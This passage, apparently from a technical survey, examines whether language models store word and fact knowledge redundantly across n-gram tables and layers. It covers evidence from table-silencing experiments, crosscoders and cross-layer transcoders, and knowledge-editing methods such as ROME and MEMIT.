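Without its table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept about 83% of its TriviaQA score, compared with 29% for Engram-27B. The larger model's backbone can evidently answer most trivia questions by itself. That model lost 70% of its PopQA score, but its answers were still well formed and only the facts were wrong, so general disruption is a less likely explanation. There is no version of either model trained without a table, so these results do not show whether the backbone would have learned the missing facts if it had been trained alone.

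Results from the same study hint that knowledge of well-known subjects is duplicated. Compressing DeepSeek's table to about one bit per number lowered scores by 6.2 points on PopQA questions about the least popular quarter of subjects, but by only 1.5 points on questions about the most popular quarter. The backbone may have its own copy of the popular facts, or the table's rows for popular subjects may be less damaged by compression.

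The gates show a similar division. In "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at the title's "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the pieces "Pian", "opl" and "ayers". Chen and colleagues also estimated each lookup's influence on the residual stream from the gate and the size of the retrieved vector. In 4,000 questions, very common rows accounted for 32% of the two-token lookups at the earlier of the two layers but only 3.8% of the influence. Rows that never appeared in a sample of 115 million tokens accounted for 14% of the lookups and 23% of the influence. The table thus contributes little where the backbone has had the most training. The gate also depends on context. For "a good", the squared gate, summed over the four streams, was more than 50 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

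Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, show gates opening on common expressions such as "By the way". But Engram-27B computes eight gates per token, and Cheng and colleagues displayed the ones that best matched recognizable phrases. Chen and colleagues combined the gates of all the streams, so their result is a better guide to the table as a whole.

These results don't show where the model stores words, because the scores that fell most were on tests of factual knowledge. The rows for "Pian", "opl" and "ayers" might supply the lexical information that these pieces form a title, or the fact that Anthony Burgess wrote the book, and losing either would lead to a wrong answer. The reading tests are a closer test of word knowledge. A model that had lost the meanings of ordinary words could hardly keep 81–93% of its performance on them, so the backbone of Engram-27B must hold those meanings in a usable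 form. This is weaker evidence about rare words, since a model can often answer a question by matching its wording to the passage. A more direct test would be to have the model define, spell or inflect rare words with the table on and off.

### Reaching the same state in fewer layers

If the table supplies whole names, the backbone should need fewer layers to assemble them. Cheng and colleagues tested this prediction with two methods that compare activity.

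The *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer to get an early prediction of the next token. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far each layer's prediction was from the model's final one. The divergence was smaller in the Engram models than in the comparison model, especially in the early layers. The stream thus approaches its final form earlier in the Engram models, but the logit lens doesn't show which information caused the difference.

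*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) measures whether two layers arrange the same inputs in a similar way. For each layer, researchers calculate the dot product of every pair of input vectors, which gives a table of similarities, K for one layer and L for the other. The score is

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how closely two such tables vary together after centering. The score is 1 if the arrangements are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating or rescaling all of a layer's vectors makes no difference, so CKA can compare two models whose individual numbers have nothing to do with each other.

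In the earlier example of the four words "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped", one layer might represent only the tense, as −1 or +1. If a second layer represents the tense as −5 or +5, the CKA between the two layers is 1. If the second layer represents only the verb, the CKA is 0. If it represents tense and verb equally strongly, the CKA is 0.71, even though it contains everything the first layer does.

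Cheng and colleagues recorded the activity at the last token of names of people, places and other entities. For each layer of Engram-27B, they found the five most similar layers of the comparison model and averaged their layer numbers, giving more weight to closer matches. Layer 5 of Engram-27B corresponded to about Layer 12 of the comparison model. The averaging exaggerates the difference at the start of the network, where even two identical models would match Layer 1 to about Layer 3 because there are no earlier layers to include. It doesn't do this at Layer 5, so the seven-layer difference there is probably real.

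This fits the idea that the table replaces early computation in the backbone, but the evidence is indirect. The vector for a name may be complete by Layer 5 even though Layers 6 to 12 still contain weights that could build it.

Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, tested the idea by leaving out a layer. Their method converts the residual stream into a series of zeros and ones, groups these into symbols, and uses sequences of two or three symbols, rather than tokens, as keys to the table. Each entry therefore stands for a pattern in the model's activity, not a particular phrase. Measured by CKA, several middle layers resembled layers two or three steps deeper in a model without the table.

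A model with this table and 23 layers averaged 52.1% on five tests, compared with 51.5% for a model with 24 layers and no table. The model with the table did worse on two tests, MMLU and PIQA, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that a table cannot fully replace depth. That may be right, but these scores only weakly support it. MMLU has four options per question, and all the models in the comparison scored between 23% and 26%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The difference on PIQA was only 0.6 points.

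The advantage of the table also shrank with more training. On the four tests common to both experiments, it averaged 1.5 points after 35 billion tokens and 0.5 points after 140 billion. Zheng and colleagues suggest that, given enough text, the plain model learns the same local patterns in its ordinary weights. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in its reproduction of Engram. With a backbone of 340 million parameters, the table lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 23.19 to 22.29. With a backbone of 1 billion parameters, trained on four times as much text, perplexity was 15.57 without the table and 15.60 with it. Tables and layers can evidently learn some of the same things, but comparing overall scores can't show whether a single model learns them in both places.

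### How much backbone a table replaces

Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, measured how many model parameters a table replaces. Kocur trained small transformers on Polish text printed before 1918, with and without Chorus, a module that adds n-gram vectors to the input embeddings and to the attention of every second layer. For each model with Chorus, Kocur worked out the equivalent size, which is the size at which a plain model would reach the same loss.

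For example, the smallest backbone, with 16 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.479 nats per token with a table of about its own size. Plain models reached 3.550 at 16 million parameters and 3.283 at 47 million. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale suggests that a plain model would need 21 million parameters, or 1.34 times the backbone, to reach the same loss. The module added 17 million parameters but lowered the loss by as much as adding about 5 million to the backbone would, so each added parameter replaced 0.31 of a backbone parameter.

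The table below also gives scores on a quiz of 688 questions about facts, in which guessing would get about 2% right.

| Backbone | Equivalent size | Backbone parameters replaced per added parameter | Quiz: plain model | Quiz: with table | Quiz: n-gram rows set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16M | ×1.34 | 0.31 | 7.6% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| 47M | ×1.29 | 0.27 | 12.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| 107M | ×1.20 | 0.19 | 16.1% | 21.1% | 4.5% |
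| 204M | ×1.18 | 0.17 | 23.0% | 21.8% | 5.4% |
| 349M | ×1.16 | 0.14 | 23.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |

The quiz results for the two largest backbones suggest that the table replaces information the other layers would otherwise store. Models with and without a table answer about the same number of questions correctly, but zeroing the n-gram rows leaves the model far below the plain one. Scores vary by up to 3.3 points between training runs, so most of the differences between the plain models and the models with a table could be chance, but the drops after zeroing the rows at these two sizes are far larger than that. Kocur points out that zeroing the rows also changes the input of every layer. The Engram test has the same problem.

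It takes many table parameters to replace one backbone parameter. The model with a 47-million-parameter backbone and a table 21.7 times as large had 1.07 billion parameters in total, but its loss was higher than that of a plain model with 107 million. Table parameters may contribute less because most rows are rarely used, or because some rows repeat what the backbone learns anyway. Kocur's measure cannot separate these explanations.

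DeepSeek's results look more favorable to tables. Cheng and colleagues kept the total size fixed and moved parameters from the experts to the table. The loss was lowest with 20–25% of the spare parameters in the table. At 60%, it was about the same as with no table. Over that range, table parameters were at least as useful as the expert parameters they replaced. But a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its experts unused for any given token, while Kocur's plain models use all of their layers' parameters for every token, so the parameters a table would replace are more useful in those models.

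Kocur tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, separately for plain models and models with a word table. This cut the table's apparent gain by 34–54% compared with using one standard rate for all models. Part of what a table appears to contribute may therefore be something a better-trained backbone would have learned without it.

The two main stores in Chorus are the n-gram rows and a second row for every token, in addition to the one in the embedding table. In the 47-million-parameter model, the module without its n-gram rows lowered the loss by 0.038 nats at the standard rate but by only 0.012 at the best rates. More than half of this part of the module consists of the second token rows. The n-gram rows lowered the loss by a further 0.039 nats at the standard rate and 0.038 at the best rates. Better training thus made most of the extra token store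 unnecessary, but the n-gram rows remained useful.

The gain from Chorus also depends on the size of the vocabulary. With 8,000 tokens, many words are split into pieces, which the n-gram rows can help to join. With 64,000 tokens, more words have their own row in the embedding table, and the gain for the same backbone fell from 0.033 bits per byte of text to 0.018. Some of the decrease came from having fewer n-gram rows, because the larger vocabulary took up part of the module's parameters. When Kocur kept the number of n-gram rows the same, the gain still fell from 0.034 to 0.024. This is some of the clearest evidence that an n-gram table overlaps with another store of words, though here that store is the embedding table, not the backbone's layers. The evidence comes mostly from single training runs at the standard learning rate, and for the largest backbone a vocabulary of 32,000 made almost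 no difference.

### A table that a model stopped using

The table in Metis-1.6, a pair of models built by a single researcher, ended up contributing almost nothing (Vollmer, 2026, *Think Twice*). The larger model, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters, plus a 1.77-billion-parameter n-gram table modeled on Engram, and runs its 20 layers twice for every token. After the main training, the average gate was between 0.0001 and 0.0031, depending on the layer and the pass. Deleting the table from the finished model lowered the loss very slightly, by less than 0.001 nats. Vollmer released both models without their tables.

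The result resembles the "repeats" row of the first table, but there is no plain Metis for comparison, and the word table may never have learned anything worth repeating. The averages could also hide a few important lookups. With an average gate of 0.0031, 1.5% of positions could still have a gate of 0.2, about the level that Chen and colleagues found at "Pianoplayers". In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 1% of the lookups in the later table accounted for 54% of its influence on PopQA questions. Vollmer measured how the deletion affected average loss, which would hardly change if the model lost its information about some rare names.

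Vollmer proposes two causes. The first two layers of Metis are Mamba-2 blocks, which update a running summary of the text instead of using attention and begin by combining each token with the three before it. The model adds the table's output only after these layers, when the backbone has already joined neighboring tokens. This would make the table redundant for detokenization, but combining "Pian", "opl" and "ayers" does not by itself supply any knowledge about the book. Ordinary transformers also combine neighboring tokens early, and Engram still helps them. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which also has layers that keep a running summary, loses a third of its PopQA score without its table.

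The other proposed cause is collisions. Each Metis table has about 1.73 million rows for 805 billion tokens of training text, so many unrelated sequences share a row and the lookup returns a noisy mixture. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about nine times as many rows per table. Kocur's tables were much smaller and still useful, but they had only about 18,000 training tokens per row, compared with about 465,000 in Metis. Collisions are therefore a plausible part of the explanation.

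Collisions would be especially harmful in Metis because its gate doesn't depend on the retrieved vector. In Vollmer's formula, the gate depends only on the residual stream, a learned vector and a learned bias, so it can't distinguish a useful entry from a collision at the same position. If the entries do more harm than good on average, training will lower the bias until the gate is shut. Engram compares the residual stream with the retrieved vector, so it can accept a good match and reject a bad one. Cheng and colleagues found that removing this comparison was one of the changes that damaged Engram most.

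Vollmer also discovered a mistake in the training. The program had never used the intended optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights, and had trained all the attention matrices with a different one from the rest of the backbone. Vollmer warns that every conclusion about the design depends on this. The mistake probably had little direct effect on the table, because the table had its own optimizer and only 3 of the 20 layers in Logos use attention. The table's learning rate is a more likely problem. Vollmer set it at twice the base rate, whereas DeepSeek used five times the base rate. Kocur cites an experiment in which n-gram tables added to an existing model brought no gain at the backbone's learning rate, and the researchers eventually trained them at fifty times that rate.

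Metis shows that a model can do without a table of this kind, but the result has too many possible causes to establish that the backbone holds a copy of the table's contents. Training the same model without a table from the start would help narrow down the causes, as would forcing the gates open to see whether the rows contain anything useful.

### Adding a table to a finished model

A word table added after training cannot take over information from a frozen backbone, because the backbone's weights don't change. Zheng and colleagues added a table to Qwen3-1.7B and trained only the added parameters on driving data. Accuracy on one driving exam rose from 50.6% to 55.7%. Training the whole model without a table raised it to 56.9%, and on a second exam the two methods reached the same score. The table added information to the model, but the backbone could have stored most of it equally well.

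As a side effect of the experiment, the model's average on five general tests fell from 72.6% to 67.0%, although no weight in the backbone had changed. The backbone still held the same information, but the table's contributions made some of it harder to use. All the silencing tests could hide knowledge in a similar way, because they remove a signal that the backbone normally receives. The drop in Engram-27B's factual scores is therefore an upper limit on what the backbone lacks, unless self-repair made the drop smaller.

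*NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a table built entirely from the model's existing embedding rows, without training. At each position, it averages the rows of the last two tokens and, separately, those of the last three. It multiplies each average by its cosine similarity to the residual stream, drops any with negative similarity, and adds the result to the stream at a few layers.

Even so, the average score on ten tests rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in all six Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. The largest gains were on programming and science questions, while PopQA scores rose by at most 0.3 points. One would expect this from a method that repeats information about recent tokens and supplies no facts.

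In Qwen3 8B, the cosine similarity between the averages and the residual stream was 0.31 at one of the two layers where NGM adds the averages and 0.14 at the other. Shuffling the positions reduced these values to 0.17 and 0.08, and using random tokens brought them close to zero. So the stream still contains a recognizable copy of the recent tokens at those layers. Much of the similarity may come from the current token alone, since every average includes it.

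The improvement suggests that a carried copy can be present but too weak for later layers to use fully. It also means that better scores with an n-gram table do not prove that the table holds something the backbone lacks. A control that injects shuffled averages of the same size would strengthen the evidence, because some of the gain might come from any small change to the stream. Some of the tests are also small. The largest gain, 6.6 points on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, amounts to about 13 questions.

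### The missing probe

These studies compare scores, losses and the overall arrangement of activity. None of them trained probes for a word's identity, lemma or inflection on matching backbones with and without a table, which would be the most direct test of whether the backbone still stores the information held in the table.

An experiment to test this could use words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern". At the last piece, "astern", a probe would try to identify the whole word after each layer of three models: a plain model, a model with a word table, and the second model with its table silenced. The silenced model should also have had some training without the table, so that a failure wouldn't simply reflect the disruption of removing it. If its probe succeeded as early and as often as the plain model's, the other layers would still be able to assemble the word. If it succeeded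 only several layers later or not at all, the table would have replaced that computation.

Showing that the layers store a duplicate of the table's information would require one more step. The researchers would remove the feed-forward outputs that resemble the whole word, first with the table active and then with it silenced. If the model could still use the word after losing either source, but not after losing both, the table and the layers would each hold enough information to supply it.

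## What does redundancy change in how a model is read and edited?

An engineer who wants to change the meaning of "northeastern" in a model has to find every place that stores it, whether in an n-gram table or in the surrounding layers. Most of the available evidence shows things like where a probe can read a word or where removing it harms the output, not every place where its meaning is stored.

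### Readable, stored and used

A fact about a word, such as "dogs" being plural, is *readable* at a layer if a probe can recover it from the layer's activations. A component *stores* the fact if its weights supply it, and a layer *uses* the fact if something the layer computes depends on it.

A model can store information in one place, carry a readable copy of it in another, and use it in a third. The embedding row for "dogs" may store the fact that the word is plural, the residual stream may carry a copy that a probe can read at Layer 20, and an attention head at Layer 25 may use that copy to make "are" more likely than "is". A researcher who looks only at Layer 20 could easily conclude, wrongly, that this layer stores or uses the information.

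| Measurement | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe recovers the plural and passes a check for memorizing | Readable at this layer | Which weights supplied it, and whether the model uses it |
| Removing the plural at this layer changes the output | Used at or after this layer | Which weights supplied it |
| The layer adds the plural again after researchers erase it from the layer's input but leave the word recognizable | Stored in this layer's weights | Whether the model normally relies on this copy |
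| Changing the layer's weights changes the output | These weights can control the output | Whether they held the original knowledge |

A negative result is weaker evidence in every row, because a probe may be too simple and a backup may compensate for a removal.

### One dictionary for each layer

Probes find only the features that a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own dictionary of features. For the activity a of one layer at one token, it computes

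f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f lists how strongly each feature is present, and â is an attempt to rebuild a from those features. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_dec, which it adds to â in proportion to its strength. Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, with a weight set by λ, so the autoencoder learns to represent each token with only a few features. One feature might be active on "dogs" and "tables" but not on "dog" or "table".

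Researchers often train a separate autoencoder for each layer. If the residual stream carries the plural from Layer 3 to Layer 30, each of those 28 autoencoders can learn its own plural feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes this problem. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary report from Anthropic, gives a hypothetical example in which two features persist through five layers and the model combines them into a third, which is present in the last three of those layers. Separate autoencoders would learn 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features where the model has three.

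### Crosscoders

To remove these repeats, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which learns a single set of features for several layers:

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l a^l + b_enc)

â^l = W_dec^l f + b_dec^l

The sum runs over the layers l. All layers share the same list f, but each feature has its own direction at each layer, so it can point one way at Layer 5 and another at Layer 15. The loss is the autoencoder's loss summed over the layers.

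A crosscoder trained on the residual stream of an 18-layer model had a substantially lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. The researchers took this as evidence of considerable redundancy across layers. At large training budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. Most of its features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, but the decline was often gradual, and many features remained fairly strong across most or all of the model.

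This redundancy is in the model's activity, so much of it could come from copies that the residual stream carries forward. If the stream only carried a feature forward, the feature's direction would stay the same, but most directions drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature was strong. This suggests that copying doesn't explain all of the redundancy, although the directions were more stable than chance would predict.

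A second crosscoder, which covered the stream before a feed-forward part and that part's output, suggests why. Some features appeared only in the stream, some only in the output, and some in both. The shared features often had quite different directions in the two places, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that feed-forward parts pass on many features in a new direction without otherwise changing them.

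A relay of this kind falls between a carried copy and a stored duplicate. The layer writes the plural into the stream again, but only because it received the plural as input. Its weights need to convert one direction into another, but they don't need to store the fact that "dogs" is plural. A crosscoder can't distinguish these cases, because it treats activity in two layers as the same feature whenever it occurs on the same inputs.

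### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward part from its input, so it can stand in for that part. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic report, the features of a *cross-layer* transcoder read the stream at one layer and write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

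In these equations, x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted feed-forward output. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero.

For studying redundancy, the main difference between a cross-layer transcoder and a crosscoder on the residual stream is that the transcoder predicts only what each feed-forward block adds, not what the stream carries forward from earlier layers. If one plural feature writes to ten layers, ten feed-forward blocks add something when it is active. This is closer to repetition in the weights, although the later blocks may only be amplifying what the earlier ones supplied.

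Ameisen and colleagues replaced every feed-forward part of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. On test prompts that the original model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, the most likely next token stayed the same 50% of the time. The cross-layer transcoder also gave shorter explanations than a separate transcoder for each layer. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the input to the answer had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

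Much of the saving came from merging repeated features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in Layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this merging can hide interactions between features. In the longer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the model works this way, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

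A dictionary can also contain several features for one word at the same layer or token. In a prompt containing "Digital", three features responded to that word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active for all twelve, and each "say 'during'" feature covered only some contexts. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. The number of features for a word therefore depends partly on dictionary size, so it is a poor estimate of how many times the model stores the word.

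### Does merging layers hide real steps?

According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), cross-layer transcoders can distinguish new features from those carried forward from earlier layers. But Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that training rewards these transcoders for blurring the distinction.

Their main evidence is a two-layer network that they built by hand and describe in a post with the same title on the forum LessWrong. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons with four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which equals 1 only if a is +1 and b is −1. The single neuron in the second layer adds the four results and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

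One network can't produce its final answer without its second-layer neuron. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs nevertheless reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. Anyone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second layer repeats something already computed in the first.

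Lange and colleagues trace this to the penalty for active features. The usual version treats a feature's directions for all layers as one long vector and penalizes its length. By Pythagoras's theorem, a feature that writes with equal strength to four layers incurs only twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. An early feature that skips the intermediate steps therefore incurs a smaller penalty than an accurate chain.

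The results on real models fit this explanation. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder.

The MIT software license contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Using separate transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found late features that promote any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling", and others that promote present-tense verbs in general. Together, these features make the model almost certain to predict "sell". When the researchers steered against the present-tense features, the model predicted "selling" instead. A similar change occurred in a license they had invented.

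The late layers thus seem to handle the lemma and the inflection separately. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the present-tense features, and its version of the computation looked like a memorized license. The steering experiment is good evidence that the missing features matter. But Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the separate transcoders could be showing steps that Gemma doesn't perform. Such transcoders can also misrepresent a network, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows with a toy model that computes absolute values.

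The proposed fix is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. One reader of the post had already tried this while training transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. The penalty may therefore not be the main cause in large models, or its effect may depend on other training details.

More recent transcoders still have the same imbalance. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base that can distribute 360 active features per token across 36 layers. It used an average of 14.4 features in layer 16 but only 0.9 in the last layer, whose output it rebuilt partly from features in earlier layers. In the first 27 layers, it was more accurate than a version that had to use ten features in every layer, but in the last nine it was less accurate. The late layers' own features must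 therefore have supplied something that the earlier ones did not fully replace. About 27% of the variation in the feed-forward outputs remained unexplained, which could include considerable word knowledge that neither version captured.

Lange and colleagues propose a direct test that removes the first layer's output from the second layer's input and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The plural should survive if both layers compute it independently, but weaken or disappear if the second layer needs the first one's result. This test could distinguish a stored duplicate from a relay, which none of the dictionaries can do.

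### An edit can succeed where the fact is not stored

Suppose two layers each add 3 to the logit of an old answer, for a total of 6, and the new answer has a logit of 0. If an engineer deletes one layer's contribution, the old answer's logit falls to 3, and the model still gives the old answer. If the engineer instead changes one layer so that it also adds 8 to the new answer's logit, the model gives the new answer, even though both copies of the old one remain. A rephrased question that halves the effect of this edit would lower the new answer's logit to 4, and the model would give the old answer again.

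Most editing research concerns facts, and its best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward part. Its developers chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activity in a few layers at a time. If the probability rises to 0.462, restoring those layers has recovered half of the lost probability.

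Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they ran causal tracing and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

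Edits at layer 6, ROME's default, scored 99% on average, even though tracing located many facts in other layers, such as 16–20. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

The second comparison is less striking than it looks, because average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably came from the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. They also tried tasks in which location should matter more, such as erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%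 of the variation.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others, and they summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored. It is also weak evidence that the fact was duplicated, because editing a layer that never held the fact can still override it.

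### What remains after an edit

If the old fact survives an edit, it should be recoverable. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, edited facts such as "Marie Curie discovered radium", replacing "radium" with "krypton". They used ROME and MEMIT, a related method that spreads its changes over several layers. They searched for a mask, a fixed set of positions in the edited matrix whose weights they set to zero. They trained each mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others involving the same ten kinds of facts.

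| Method and model | Weights removed from the edited matrix | Unseen edits reversed | Top prediction same as before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the model again gives the original answer a higher probability than the new one. The last column is the stronger evidence, because a mask that only damaged the edits would not be expected to restore the model's original predictions. The mask was not trained on these facts, so it can't have memorized the answers.

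Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the old fact without erasing it. The changed weights write an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and attention in later layers concentrates on that signal. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87, while the original model gave the true answers 0.045. Applying the mask before editing reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%, so the edits depend heavily on the weights the mask removes.

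They present this as an explanation of how changing one layer can work even if a model can retrieve a fact by several routes. But their result doesn't establish that there were several routes. ROME adds its change to the existing matrix, and the mask leaves about 85–90% of that matrix in place, so the old fact could have survived in the edited layer. To find a stored duplicate, they would have to disable that layer's contribution to the fact completely and check whether the model can still answer.

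Other recent work has not settled where models store facts. *SCAN* (2026) traced 1,000 facts in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B and found the most important components concentrated in the shallow layers and the middle-to-deep layers. The two groups could hold copies of the same fact, or they could carry out two steps, first identifying the subject and later retrieving the fact. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists how facts are distributed across layers and components as an open problem. It also warns that many edits are superficial because they change the model's answer but don't support reasoning from the new fact.

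Overriding can also affect prompts that an edit should leave alone, as in the AlphaEdit experiment, where similar wording made the spillover worse.

### Editing words instead of facts

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) explains that editing research has concentrated on facts because they come in clear units, with definite answers and established tests. It is an open question whether the findings apply to other kinds of knowledge.

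The closest evidence on word forms comes from *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They looked for the feed-forward neurons in BERT that most influence the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" before a noun. One neuron stood out for the singular words and another for the plural ones. Silencing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with other plural modifiers such as "several", which they had not used to find it.

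Yet editing these neurons hardly changed BERT's decisions. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", BERT preferred the correct word 100% of the time before the edit and 94.8% afterwards, the largest drop in any of the tests. The neurons clearly carry information about grammatical number, but BERT can usually choose the right form without them. Other neurons may hold the same information, or BERT may have favoured the correct word so strongly that even a large drop in its probability didn't change the choice. Silencing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but usually appears with plural ones, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together more than a rule of grammar.

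Niu and colleagues also used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edit carried over to other sentences about "the authors" but not to those about "the pilots", so it changed what follows one phrase and left the general pattern of agreement intact.

In a similar edit, the researchers changed "To treat my toothache, I should see a dentist" to end in "lawyer", but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". Although this edit targeted a fact, it comes closer to word meaning because it shows that a change can affect one word without affecting its synonyms.

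Editing a word's meaning would raise a problem that editing most facts doesn't, because the same word can reach the edited layer through several spellings and token splits. An engineer who redefined "advanced" would also need to test "Advanced" and the split "ad" plus "vanced". If the new meaning appeared for only some of these versions, the edit would have changed one way the model retrieves the word's meaning but not another.

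### When redundancy helps

Redundancy makes single tests misleading, as in the example of two components that can each supply the past tense. It can also help researchers find a feature, because if the feature is present in 28 layers, they can look for it in any of them. A reading from several layers may also be more reliable than one from a single layer.

If three probes at different layers each identify the plural correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 97.2% of the time. But layers share a residual stream, so probes on them will often be wrong about the same words, and the gain will be smaller. If the layers contain only copies carried forward from an earlier layer, an error in the original will appear in all of them.

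Some evidence suggests that repeated features are easier to work with. Lange and colleagues expected a cross-layer transcoder to make steering easier because it lists each feature only once, but they often found steering harder. They did not measure this systematically, and the merged features may have been harder to steer because they were inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues see an advantage in merging, because a researcher who misses one link in a long chain of repeated features can't trace the computation further back. The correlation penalty in Oskin's model, which made single-unit edits possible, removes repetition more directly because it changes the model itself.

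### Changing several components at once

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by intervening on all the copies together. Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles by hand and suppress the whole group. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group made "basketball" much less likely but had less effect on the other group. This supports their view that the two groups work in parallel. However, they usually choose the range of layers where the intervention has the largest effect, and they acknowledge that such tests are coarse.

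Joint tests also require a researcher to know which components belong together. There are too many possible groups of layers to test them all, as there are with the neurons in a single layer. Even a model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion possible groups of layers. Sajjad and colleagues describe the search for the right group of neurons as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

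Researchers therefore use approximations. They can build up a group step by step, keeping only the most promising candidates, or train a mask that selects many components at once, much as Holmov and colleagues did with weights. A trained mask avoids testing each combination but may find one sufficient group and miss another. This is a serious weakness for editing because the missed group may restore the old answer.
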